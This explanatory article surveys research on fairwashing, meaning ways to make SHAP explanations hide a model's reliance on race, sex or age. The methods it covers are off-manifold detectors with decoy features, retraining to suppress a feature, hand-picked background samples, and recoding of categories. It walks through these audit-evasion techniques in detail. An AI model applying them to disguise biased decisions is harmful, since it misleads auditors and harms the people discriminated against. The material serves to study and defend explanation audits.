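Yes, a model can base its decisions on race alone and still have SHAP explanations that rank a harmless feature first. Researchers have also retrained a model so that it no longer responds to the sex column, although its predictions for real people hardly changed. Both demonstrations work because marginal SHAP runs the model on off-manifold inputs. Using fair-looking explanations to hide an unfair model is called fairwashing.

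### A separate rule for artificial inputs

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues imagined a company that wants to use a biased model for bail, parole or credit decisions. Customers and regulators can submit inputs and see the outputs, and they will reject the model if explanations reveal the bias. The company therefore wants a model that discriminates in practice but looks harmless under SHAP.

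Such a model is possible because the mixtures that marginal SHAP creates often look unlike any real case, so a program can learn to recognise them. The disguised model uses such a detector to apply the biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. SHAP runs the model mostly on artificial inputs, so it mostly measures the harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS (6,172 defendants), Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). For each dataset, their biased rule used only a protected feature. The COMPAS rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The Communities and Crime rule used the percentage of white residents, and the German Credit rule used the applicant's sex.

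The harmless rule used a decoy, a feature chosen to draw credit away from the protected one. For the two crime datasets, the decoy was a made-up column with no connection to race. For German Credit, it was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Kernel SHAP produced the explanations for the tenth of each dataset held back for testing, using ten cluster centres as the background data.

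The disguise moved the protected feature out of first place in the ranking in 100% of the Communities and Crime cases, 84% of the COMPAS cases and 85% of the German Credit cases. Race still came first for about one COMPAS defendant in six, so the SHAP results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the explanations did not flag the protected feature as important in any test case.

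### Where the credit goes

A simplified example shows why the disguise works and why it is imperfect. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features, including race and a decoy. The openly biased version returns 1 if race is 1 and 0 otherwise. The disguised version does the same when a person's record is complete, but returns the decoy's value when any feature is missing. Its average output is 1/2 when the decoy is missing. For a person whose race is coded 1, the output is 1, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 1/2.

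| Model | Race | Decoy | Each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly biased | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One decoy, which agrees with race | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| One decoy, which disagrees with race | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Two decoys, which agree with race | 0 | +0.25 each | 0 |
| Two decoys, which disagree with race | +0.10 | −0.15 each | +0.10 |

If the decoy agrees with race, SHAP gives the decoy all the credit. If it disagrees, the output falls to 0 when the decoy is added and stays there until the last feature is added. The record is then complete, so the model applies the biased rule and the output jumps to 1. SHAP credits that jump to the last feature added. Each feature comes last in a tenth of the orders, so race gets +0.1, no more than each of the eight features that the model never uses.

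This follows from local accuracy, which requires the attributions to account for the model's actual output. Credit for the part that the decoy didn't produce must therefore go to other features. Slack and colleagues gave the same reason for their weaker results with two decoys, where the harmless rule depended on both in combination. Race then lost first place in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the Communities and Crime cases. In the example, two decoys that disagree with race have attributions of only 0.15 in absolute size, against 0.10 for race. A small error in the estimates, or a few mixtures that are mistaken for real data, could put race first.

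LIME doesn't require its numbers to add up in this way, and it was easier to fool. With one decoy, LIME no longer ranked the protected feature first in any case from the two crime datasets. With two, it ranked the decoys first and second in nearly every case.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* and got nearly identical results. This shows that the result is reproducible, but it is not a fully independent check because they mostly used the original code.

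Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated all five SHAP tests in *Rule of Thumb*. The table compares their results with the original ones and also shows how often the protected feature was still among the top three.

| Dataset | Decoys | Lost first place (2020) | Lost first place (2026) | Still in top three (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 | 85% | 100% | 45% |
| COMPAS | 1 | 84% | 98% | 77% |
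| COMPAS | 2 | 67% | 65% | 71% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100% | 96% | 54% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 71% | 99% | 38% |

The disguise worked at least as well as in 2020 in three of the five tests and nearly as well in the other two. The largest difference is in Communities and Crime with two decoys, where race still ranked first in 29% of cases in 2020 but only 1% in 2026. The number of columns may matter. In the simplified example, the credit that can't go to the decoys is spread over all the features, so race gets a smaller share when there are more features, and Communities and Crime has many more columns than COMPAS. But the number of columns can't explain why the two datasets gave such similar results in 2020.

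The last column shows that with one decoy, race was still among the top three features for 77% of COMPAS defendants, usually in second place. An auditor who asked only for the main reason would almost never see race, while one who read three reasons for each of several defendants would probably notice it. Even then, the auditor might underestimate its role, because the model used only race for cases it classified as real.

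### How much of the bias survived the disguise?

Disguising a biased model helps a dishonest lender only if the model still discriminates. Slack and colleagues measured how often the models built to fool SHAP made the same predictions as the openly biased ones on held-out real cases. The predictions matched for 91% of COMPAS defendants, 80% of German Credit applicants and only 75% of communities. The models built to fool LIME matched the openly biased ones every time.

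The two models can differ only when the detector misclassifies a real case as artificial and the harmless rule gives a different answer from the biased one. If the two rules agree half the time by chance, a disagreement rate of 25% means that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities. For those communities the model used the harmless rule, so an explanation that ranked the decoy first was correct. The 100% result for Communities and Crime therefore probably includes many cases where the model did not use the biased rule.

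This weakness doesn't seem to be inherent in the method. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the disguised models' outputs on the same three datasets from the protected feature alone, by looking at similar real cases. They were right in 95.5% to 99% of cases for the five models built to fool SHAP, so these models seem to have kept nearly all of the bias.

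The same experiment showed that some common checks on explanations share SHAP's weakness. Two of these checks change the features rated either important or unimportant in an explanation and measure how much the model's output changes. In half of the tests, the true explanation did not score better than the false one, because these checks also ran the models on artificial inputs.

### How accurate the detector has to be

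Slack and colleagues also varied the detector's accuracy on COMPAS, measured by the F1 score, which reflects both missed artificial inputs and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With a poor detector, SHAP and LIME both ranked race first. The attack began to affect SHAP at a score of about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. LIME was unaffected until the score was higher, then failed abruptly, and was highly vulnerable above 0.8. Chauhan and colleagues found the same pattern, with SHAP gradually becoming less reliable from about 0.5 and LIME failing sharply above 0.75.

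SHAP's ability to show the bias probably declines gradually as the detector improves, because SHAP averages over many coalitions. Even a crude detector can recognise mixtures with most features missing, which removes some of the credit SHAP gives to race, but mixtures that differ from a real person in one or two values are much harder to recognise, so race still gets credit from those.

Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's SHAP and LIME values to try to combine the strengths of the two methods. The product still identified race at detector scores where SHAP alone had begun to fail. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the disguised models had been designed to fool either SHAP or LIME, and nobody had yet built one to fool the combination.

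The company doesn't need to know the auditor's exact settings. Slack and colleagues designed their COMPAS model for a background of ten cluster centres, but it hid its bias equally well against five or fifteen, and even better against a row of zeros. These backgrounds probably make SHAP's artificial inputs easier for the model to detect than real rows would, because they add artificial values as well as impossible combinations. The choice of method mattered more than the settings, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

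The demonstrations also use a rule based only on race, which is much cruder than anything a lender is likely to use, so they don't show how well the disguise would hide a small bias in a model with many legitimate inputs. They assume that the auditor can't read the code, where a separate rule for artificial inputs could look suspicious. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, notes that such work provides specific constructions rather than a universal proof of impossibility.

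Other kinds of explanation can be fooled too. Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, gives the example of a rejected applicant who is told to earn $1,000 more a year, while someone in on the scheme needs only $10 more. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, altered a model's outputs after it produced them. This brought the SHAP value for sex close to zero and also shifted standard measures of fairness.

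### A model that no longer responds to sex

In 2020, Frye and colleagues hid a model's dependence on sex without a detector or a decoy. They trained a neural network to predict high incomes from 13 features in the Adult dataset, and it was 85% accurate on test data. They then trained it further, with a penalty whenever changing only the sex column changed the output.

The retrained network had the same test accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but marginal SHAP now gave sex a global attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP explained the two networks similarly, as expected for models that agree on nearly all real cases.

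Frye and colleagues explain that a model can replace the sex column with other columns that reveal a person's sex. For example, suppose every man in the data is a husband and every woman is a wife. A model that adds 10 points for husbands then gives every person in the data the same score as a model that adds 10 points for men, but marginal SHAP no longer attributes those points to sex.

The zero for sex is accurate in one respect, because changing that column has no effect on the output. The disguised COMPAS model, by contrast, did use the race column for real defendants. The retrained network misleads only a reader who takes the zero to mean that it treats men and women alike. A lender that deleted the sex column could get the same zero without trying to hide anything.

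### Does the retrained model still discriminate?

Frye and colleagues argue that two models that behave equivalently on real data have the same gender bias. That is true by definition if every prediction is the same, but here 1.5% of the predictions changed, and the effect on bias depends on whose they were. Suppose a third of the people are women, and the original network predicted a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women. If every changed prediction moved a woman from low to high, the figure for women would rise to 12.5%, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 12.5. If the changes were spread evenly, the gap would hardly change. Most of any large gap therefore probably survived, but measuring how much would require separate figures for men and women.

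A remaining gap doesn't by itself prove discrimination. The network's task was to predict actual incomes from 1994, and if more men than women earned over $50,000, an accurate model will reproduce the difference. Whether this is unfair depends on the prediction's use. A statistician describing the 1994 labour market could defend the gap more easily than a lender deciding who gets a loan.

It also depends on which features produce the gap. Proxy discrimination means using a feature that stands in for a protected one to treat people differently. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) note in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* that being recorded as a husband or a wife can reveal a person's sex. In the example above, a married man and a married woman with otherwise identical records get different scores only because one is recorded as a husband and the other as a wife.

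Working hours are a harder case. If women in the data work fewer paid hours on average, a model that uses hours will predict lower incomes for them. But hours also help predict income among women alone, so they carry information unrelated to sex. A lender could defend using hours on those grounds, while a critic could reply that the effect on women is the same whatever the reason. SHAP can't settle this dispute, because the attribution it gives to hours doesn't separate the part that reflects a person's work from the part that reflects their sex.

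Dimanov and colleagues show that a model can be unfair to a group even when the protected feature has an attribution of zero. In their example, a model ignores age and uses only one other feature. The data contain one young person and four mature people. The young person deserves a good outcome but doesn't get it, while both of the mature people who deserve one do. The approval rate among deserving people is therefore 0% for the young and 100% for the mature, although changing anyone's age would make no difference. The example is artificial because it has only one young person, but it proves that zero attribution doesn't rule out even the largest possible gap in approval rates.

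They also tested this on real data by retraining neural networks to hide ten protected features across four datasets, including sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. They checked the results with six explanation methods. In Adult, SHAP had ranked sex among the top five features for about 3,800 people in the training data. After retraining, it did so for fewer than one person on average over ten runs. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the feature.

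Dimanov and colleagues' networks changed more than Frye and colleagues' did. Between 7% and 19% of test predictions differed from the original, and about 10% did when the protected feature was sex in the Adult dataset. The SHAP results are also weaker evidence about Kernel SHAP or Tree SHAP, because they came from a version that estimates attributions from the slope of the network's output. Dimanov and colleagues trained the networks to have almost no slope in the protected feature at the training points, but a network can be flat near both "male" and "female" and still give the two different outputs. Frye and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising the effect of switching sex on the network's output.

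Dimanov and colleagues found signs that their networks still used the hidden features. The networks were more accurate than ones trained with the protected feature held constant, which could learn only from the other features. On six standard fairness measures, some networks became less fair after retraining, some became fairer and others stayed about the same, although the protected feature had almost vanished from the explanations in every case.

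## Can the ranking be changed without changing the model?

A company can sometimes push a protected feature down the ranking without changing the model. SHAP also needs background data and a table of inputs, and the company often controls both. It can select background rows that make the feature look unimportant, or it can recode the feature, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges.

Selecting rows leaves every prediction as it was. Recoding changes what goes into the model, so it can change some predictions. (Khan and Khan's method also leaves the model's internals alone, but it swaps scores between people, so it changes the decisions themselves.)

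### How selected rows move an attribution

Because marginal SHAP averages over the background rows, an attribution depends on the mix of rows. Suppose comparisons with four rows give a protected feature these attributions:

| Background row | Attribution | Equal weights | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
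| Weighted average | | −0.1 | 0 |

The feature lowers the output by 0.1 with equal weights but seems to have no effect with the selected weights. A company can change the weights by supplying more rows like the fourth and fewer like the first. Every row could still describe a real person and every comparison could be correct, so an auditor would find no error in the calculation.

Drawing random samples until one gives a convenient answer works much less well. If the four kinds of row are equally common, the average of 200 random rows typically differs from −0.1 by only about 0.016. An average of zero would be more than six times as far off, which practically never happens by chance, so a company that wants zero has to choose the rows deliberately.

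Analysts also choose background data for honest reasons, such as comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones. The choice becomes deceptive when the company presents hand-picked rows as a random sample.

### The audit scenario

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which a company could change the ranking without changing its model. The company keeps its model and dataset confidential. The auditor first asks for every person's sex and model score, and finds that women score lower than men on average. The company replies that the model doesn't rely on sex and that the gap comes from other features, some of which may be acceptable grounds for a decision.

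A gap in hiring rates between men and women sometimes reflects a real requirement of the job. In one simulation, an employer hiring people to carry heavy objects considers only height and muscle mass. It hires 73% of men and 11% of women because the simulated men are taller and more muscular on average. The employer could argue that the job requires strength, so the auditor uses SHAP to find out how much of the gap comes from the sex column itself.

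To do this, the auditor explains the women's outputs using men as the background data. Averaged over all pairs of a woman and a man, the attributions add up to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. If women average 40 points and men 60, for example, the attributions add up to −20. An attribution of −15 for sex would suggest that the model relies heavily on sex, while −1 would support the company.

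For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor full records for only a sample of each group. It picks the women at random but chooses which men to include. The auditor runs the standard SHAP library on these records and gets the same attributions as the company, so reproducing the result does not protect against this manipulation.

### Why it matters which men are in the sample

The auditor compares women with men, so the company can choose only which men to include in the background. It can't bring the attribution for sex to zero by supplying a background of women.

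For some models, that choice makes no difference. If a model takes 15 points off every woman's score, whatever her other features, each comparison with a man attributes exactly −15 to sex, so selecting different men can't change the average. Selection can change the attribution only if the effect of sex depends on other features. Most tree models and neural networks have such interactions, and so does logistic regression when SHAP explains its probabilities rather than its log-odds.

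Suppose a model gives 0 points to women with little experience and 20 points to everyone else. An auditor explains the score of one of these women.

| Man in the background | His output | Attribution of sex | Attribution of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little experience | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Long experience | 20 | −10 | −10 |

The first man differs from her only in sex, so SHAP attributes the whole gap to sex. The second differs in both respects, and either advantage alone would have been enough for 20 points, so SHAP splits the credit equally between the two.

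If half of the company's men have little experience, a random sample of the men gives about −15 for sex and −5 for experience. A sample of only experienced men gives −10 for each, so sex no longer ranks first. The total is −20 either way, so the credit that sex loses goes to experience, which is easier for the company to defend. The auditor can't detect the selection by comparing the sample's outputs with those of all the company's men, because every man has the same output.

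### Results of the 46 attacks

Fool SHAP, a method by Laberge and colleagues, searches for a sample that shrinks the protected feature's attribution while keeping the model's outputs on the sample similar to its outputs on the whole group. It adapts work by Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a company can select data that make an unfair model look fair on standard fairness measures.

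They tested Fool SHAP on four datasets. Three appeared earlier: COMPAS, with race as the protected feature; Adult, with sex; and Communities and Crime, with the percentage of white residents. The fourth, Marketing, covers 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank and is used to predict who will open a term deposit. Its protected feature is whether the customer is between 30 and 60. The models were neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting models. The auditor received 200 rows from each group.

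| Dataset | Protected feature | Median reduction in its attribution |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing | Age | About 90% |
| Adult | Sex | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | Percentage of white residents | About 50% |

Across 46 attacks, Fool SHAP reduced the attribution more than repeated random sampling did on every dataset. The most successful attacks on Adult and on Communities and Crime also reduced it by about 90%. Laberge and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends partly on luck. It probably also depends on how strongly the protected feature interacts with the others, since a model without such interactions would give the company nothing to exploit.

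These figures measure the size of the attribution, and the effect on the ranking is less clear. If sex has −12 points and the next feature −5, halving the attribution for sex leaves it in first place. But in one example from Adult, sex had the most negative attribution and fell to sixth place. An auditor who read only the top five reasons for the gap between women and men would not have seen sex listed.

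### Why the auditor's tests failed

The auditor in the scenario has the model's outputs for everyone but full records only for the samples. The auditor uses two statistical tests to check whether the outputs in each sample look like a random draw from the whole group. The Wald test compares averages, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions by finding the score at which the share of people below it differs most between the sample and the whole group.

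Together, the two tests raised a false alarm for 3.8% to 5.0% of honest samples, within the intended limit of 5%. But they consistently failed to detect Fool SHAP.

These tests can miss the manipulation partly because they compare only outputs, and people with the same output can have very different attributions for a protected feature. The sample is also small. With 200 rows on each side and the same limit on false alarms, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a difference only when the shares of rows below some score differ by at least about 16 percentage points. A company could change the mix of people considerably without causing such a large difference.

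Laberge and colleagues also designed the attack with these two tests in mind. Their results show that a company that knows which tests to expect can pass them, but not whether Fool SHAP would pass a test the company had not anticipated. The attack works only if the company, rather than the auditor, chooses the rows.

The experiments are also limited to marginal SHAP, and the main results concern one protected feature at a time. The second limit matters for the Adult dataset, where relationship and marital status can also reveal a person's sex. In a preliminary trial, Laberge and colleagues tried to shrink the attributions of all three features at once. Two shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. An auditor who looked at all three might still have noticed a problem.

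### Altering the background data

Before Fool SHAP, Baniecki and Biecek manipulated SHAP by changing the values in the data (*Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, 2022). Their method works with any type of model, and they tested it on prediction tasks from healthcare and finance. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes altered copies of a dataset and keeps those that bring the attributions closer to a chosen target. They also saw the method as a way to check how stable an explanation is when the data change.

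The algorithm swaps values between rows and adds random noise without regard to correlations, so it can produce rows that don't describe a realistic person, known as off-manifold inputs. A model's outputs for such rows are hard to predict, which makes it difficult to keep the distribution of outputs looking normal. Fool SHAP avoids this problem because it uses only real rows.

Laberge and colleagues compared Fool SHAP with the older genetic algorithm. On Marketing and on Communities and Crime, the auditor's tests quickly detected the genetic algorithm's changes, perhaps because it is hard to alter so many features (20 and 98, respectively) without producing odd rows. On Adult, the tests detected the changes less often, but the algorithm reduced the attribution for sex by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. The comparison favours Fool SHAP because the genetic algorithm was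 not designed to keep the altered data similar to the original.

In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) accept that Fool SHAP manipulates SHAP more effectively than their own method. They also list attacks on the data among those that existing defences did not clearly address. Most defences of SHAP at the time targeted disguised models like those Slack and colleagues built, so they had nothing to detect when an undisguised model was explained using selected background data.

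In one example from the survey, an attacker could exaggerate or conceal the apparent effect of sex in a model of heart-attack risk by altering three other features, without touching the protected column. The example used a partial dependence plot, a chart of a model's average output at each value of a feature, rather than SHAP. But SHAP attributions also depend on the other columns whenever features interact, so an auditor who checks only the protected column could miss an important change.

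### Recoding a feature

A company can also change an attribution by changing how the data represent a feature. Analysts often group ages into ranges, called buckets, for reasons unrelated to explanations. If the model needs a number, they replace each person's age with one value for the whole bucket.

Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to the output for each year of age, and the average age in the background data is 45. The attribution to age for a 30-year-old is 0.02 × (30 − 45) = −0.30. If the company codes everyone under 50 as 40 and everyone else as 60, and the background average stays at 45, the same person's attribution is 0.02 × (40 − 45) = −0.10.

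| Actual age | Age after recoding | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 49 | 40 | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 60 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The average stays the same if each bucket's code is the average age of the background rows in it, but other codes can change it. If the average rose to 47, for instance, the 30-year-old's attribution would be −0.14. Recoding also doesn't lower age's importance for everyone. In the table, the 49-year-old's attribution changes sign and becomes slightly larger in magnitude.

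For the 30-year-old, the model's output also rises by 0.20, the same amount as the attribution. The new attribution is correct for a 40-year-old whose record is otherwise the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves more generally that, for Kernel SHAP, recoding a feature before it enters a fixed model gives the same attributions as explaining the recoded person against recoded background data. This is because SHAP mixes rows one column at a time, so recoding before or after the mixing gives the same result.

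Recoding age into buckets changes the attribution because it discards information. Replacing years with months would have no effect if the software converted them back before running the model. Putting a 30-year-old and a 49-year-old in the same bucket removes a difference that the model would otherwise have used.

### Twenty places or four?

Hwang and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 using gradient boosting models and two Virginia datasets from the same survey. ACS Income has eight features. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 records and 16 features, and the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance.

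In one audit scenario, a vendor prepares the data and the auditor receives only the prepared version. The auditor can run the model on it but never sees the original ages. Bucketing age is a standard step in preparing data, so the vendor doesn't have to do anything that looks suspicious.

Hwang and colleagues found that bucketing age moved it by as much as 20 places in the ranking, but they trained a new model on each version of the data. Their result therefore doesn't show what recoding does to the explanation of a fixed model. A model trained on coarse age ranges has less information about age and may really rely on it less.

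ACS Income has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists the yes-or-no columns of each categorical feature separately. Many of those columns may have tiny attributions, so a small change in age's attribution could move age past many of them. Splitting a feature can also confuse readers. Hwang and colleagues point out that when smoking is split into one column for smokers and one for non-smokers, SHAP may give a large attribution to both or to only one.

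Their other experiments were meant to keep the model fixed. For one person in ACS Income, they bucketed age by replacing the exact value with the median of one of 12 equally wide ranges. Age fell from first place to fifth, and the absolute value of its attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, probably in log-odds. (The paper reports a drop of five positions, but it is four, and one passage gives the original attribution as −0.59.) Both explanations were consistent with the model's negative prediction. In ACS Public Coverage, bucketing almost eliminated the attribution for a 22-year-old's age, because this unusually low age now had the same code as the ages of older people.

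Hwang and colleagues then used a search program to find age ranges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible. On average, age ranked about the same as or lower than it did with exact ages, and the effect was largest with only a few ranges. In the set-up, they describe a model trained on the original data, but they later say the model always trains on the recoded feature. The results are good evidence that recoding can lower age's rank, but this inconsistency makes the size of the effect for a fixed model less certain.

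### Merging race categories

Race has no natural order, so Hwang and colleagues recoded it by merging the original categories, which were White, Black, Asian and Other. The merger with the largest effect put White and Black people in one group and everyone else in another. On ACS Public Coverage, this merger brought the importance of race close to zero.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own and that merging dilutes it. The background data probably contribute too. Most people in Virginia are White or Black, so after the merge a Black person has the same race code as most of the background rows. Replacing a code with an identical one doesn't change the prediction, so most comparisons give race an attribution of zero. A model could treat Black and White people very differently without this explanation showing it.

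Merging the White category with either the Black or the Asian category also brought race's importance close to zero in some of the retrained models. In those models, the low attribution may be accurate, because a model trained with one code for two groups can't use the race column to tell them apart. An auditor needs to know whether the company recoded race before training the model or only before running SHAP.

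### How far did the predictions change?

If recoding changes the inputs, some predictions should change too. Hwang and colleagues measured this with what they call fidelity, the share of people for whom the attributions still add up to the model's original decision. Attributions always add up to the model's output for the input SHAP receives, so in the remaining cases the recoded input should lead to the opposite decision.

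| Recoding | Changed decisions, ACS Income | Changed decisions, ACS Public Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Age in two ranges | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| Age in three ranges | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Age in seven ranges | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| White and Black merged, Asian and Other merged | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The recodings with the fewest age ranges hid age best but also changed the most decisions. With two ranges, about one in nine explanations on ACS Income describes a decision the model didn't make. An auditor could notice this by comparing the explanations with the original decisions. Merging race categories is harder to spot because it changed only about one decision in fifty.

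A lender that has to explain only one rejection faces less risk. It can look for a recoding that lowers age's rank and still rejects that applicant, regardless of how it affects other applicants. The applicant's underlying score may still change, as the 30-year-old's did in the linear example.

Patel measured the effect of ordinary recodings more carefully in November 2026. He trained a random forest on Adult, kept it fixed, and explained its predictions for 120 people using their exact ages and using three, five or ten age ranges. He also ran Kernel SHAP several times on the exact ages to allow for random variation. Recoding changed age's attribution 2.4 to 59 times as much as a rerun typically did. The largest changes came with three equally wide ranges, where the model received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. In that test, the median change was about two percentage points, and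 5.8% of decisions changed. In the other tests, 0.8% to 3.3% of decisions changed.

The typical person still had the same top three features after every recoding, and the order of all 12 features stayed almost the same. With age split into three equally wide ranges, its rank changed for 80% of people, but usually by only one or two places.

Hwang and colleagues may have found larger shifts because they searched for age ranges that would demote age, while Patel used standard ones. Another possible reason is that Patel kept each categorical feature as a single column, which left fewer small attributions for age to fall below. The datasets and models also differed. Patel's results suggest that an analyst who buckets age for ordinary reasons will seldom change the top of the ranking. They are less reassuring about a company that tries many recodings for one applicant, because a ranking that is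 stable for the typical person may still change for others, and 120 people from one dataset are too few to show how common those exceptions are.

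## Does restricting SHAP to realistic inputs solve the problem?

Restricting SHAP to realistic inputs solves only part of the problem. If SHAP never runs the model on unrealistic inputs, a separate rule for those inputs can't hide the model's bias. But someone has to estimate which inputs are realistic, and errors in that estimate can distort the ranking or give a company another way to influence it. Some researchers have tried to estimate conditional SHAP more accurately, while others have proposed new value functions that give unrealistic inputs less weight or exclude them.

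### Matching rows

Conditional SHAP needs the model's average output for people who share the known feature values. The most direct way to estimate it is to find those people in the data, which Sundararajan and Najmi describe as a process of elimination. The program starts with every row and takes the features in some order. At each step, it deletes the rows that differ from the explained input on the next feature and credits that feature with the resulting change in the average output. It then averages each feature's credit over the possible orders.

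This works when each feature has only a few possible values, but it fails when values are rarely repeated. Suppose the bank's table gave the 32-year-old applicant's age in days, and income and balance to the cent, so that no other row shared any of the three values. Matching on the first feature, whichever it is, leaves only the applicant's row, and the average drops from 70% to 48%. That feature gets the full −22 points and the other two get nothing. Since each feature comes first in a third of the orders, each averages −7.3 points. Any model with the same average prediction and the same prediction for this applicant would get the same attributions, even one that used only income.

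Sundararajan and Najmi call this problem sparsity. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would give all ten features identical attributions, although the model uses only three. One remedy is to count close values as matches. They tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but the choice changed the attributions, and they found no clear way to choose a tolerance.

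### The drug-use test

Frye and colleagues used row matching on data where sparsity was not a problem. The data had ten yes-or-no features, each recording whether a person had used a particular drug, such as ecstasy or mushrooms. They trained a random forest to predict whether the person had also used LSD. It was right for 82.2% of the test cases, compared with about 57% for always giving the more common answer.

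They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and used its accuracy as the value function. In this second calculation, a feature's attribution is the average gain in accuracy from adding that feature to a forest's training data. The original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over many people, agreed with these gains.

Path-dependent Tree SHAP is designed to approximate conditional SHAP, but its values roughly followed marginal SHAP instead. They were larger than marginal SHAP values for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and that the method favours features near the top of a tree.

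Conditional SHAP and retraining agree for a mathematical reason. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average output for people who share certain features is the true probability of LSD use for those people. A forest trained on those features alone estimates the same probability. The test therefore supports using conditional SHAP to find which features predict LSD use, but it doesn't show which columns the original forest relied on.

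### Generative models and masked inputs

For continuous features, an analyst can train a generative model to produce likely values for the missing ones. The simplest kind assumes the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several features. More flexible kinds learn the relationships from the data. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each row into a few numbers and another rebuilds the row from them. They added a third network that estimates those numbers from the known features alone. The program can then generate complete rows for any coalition, run the model on them and average the outputs.

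Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the generated rows don't always keep the known values. In their tests on small photographs, the method changed parts that should have stayed fixed, such as the colour of a truck. In a loan table, the same fault could change an applicant's age from 22 to 25.

The other approach is to train a surrogate, a second model that predicts the first model's output from incomplete inputs, so the analyst doesn't have to generate any values. During training, the program hides random sets of features and penalises the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the first model's output for the complete row. This pushes the surrogate's predictions towards the conditional average. For example, if three 22-year-olds score 40, 50 and 60 and the surrogate is given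 only their age, the prediction with the smallest total penalty is 50.

Frye and colleagues measured this squared error on test data for both approaches, as well as for marginal SHAP and, where possible, row matching. A lower error is better, but it can't reach zero because the known features don't fully determine the output.

| Dataset | Marginal SHAP | Generative model | Surrogate | Row matching |
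|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Adult | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |

The surrogate was more accurate than the generative model on every dataset and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model. But an analyst has to train a new surrogate for each model being explained, while they can reuse one generative model for every model that uses the same data. Marginal SHAP's poor results are not evidence against it as an explanation, since it isn't meant to minimise this error.

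Yeh and colleagues proved that a surrogate flexible enough to reach the lowest possible error on its training rows gives the same results as row matching, so the sparsity problem returns. Their example model multiplies the first feature by 10, subtracts 10 times the second and ignores the third. They explained the input (3, −3, 10), using data in which each feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hardly any other row has a third value near 10, so knowing that value almost identifies the row. With 100,000 rows, the surrogate still gave the unused third feature slightly more credit than the other two received on average. A sampling method had the same problem with about 1,000 rows, but gave the third feature almost no credit with more than 10,000.

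This example is extreme, and its surrogate averaged nearby rows, which is already close to row matching. Yeh and colleagues accept that techniques to prevent memorisation may avoid the problem. Frye and colleagues chose their surrogates' settings using rows held back from training, which should penalise memorisation. The risk is probably greatest for people with unusual records, because the surrogate has few similar cases to learn from.

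### How good are the newest estimates?

An analyst can also train a separate surrogate for each coalition instead of one for all of them. This has tended to be more accurate, but even eight features require 254 surrogates. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoided this training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new table as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen used it to predict the original model's output from only the known columns.

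Olsen and Christensen compared TabPFN with existing methods on simulated data and five real datasets. TabPFN was the most accurate in most cases. Otherwise it was only slightly worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time. In the simulation, which had eight normally distributed features, methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution did best. Those methods became notably less accurate when the researchers switched to a different distribution. With real data, an analyst seldom knows whether such an assumption holds.

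With TabPFN, each coalition takes less computation to evaluate, but the number of coalitions stays the same. Olsen and Christensen therefore used only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition.

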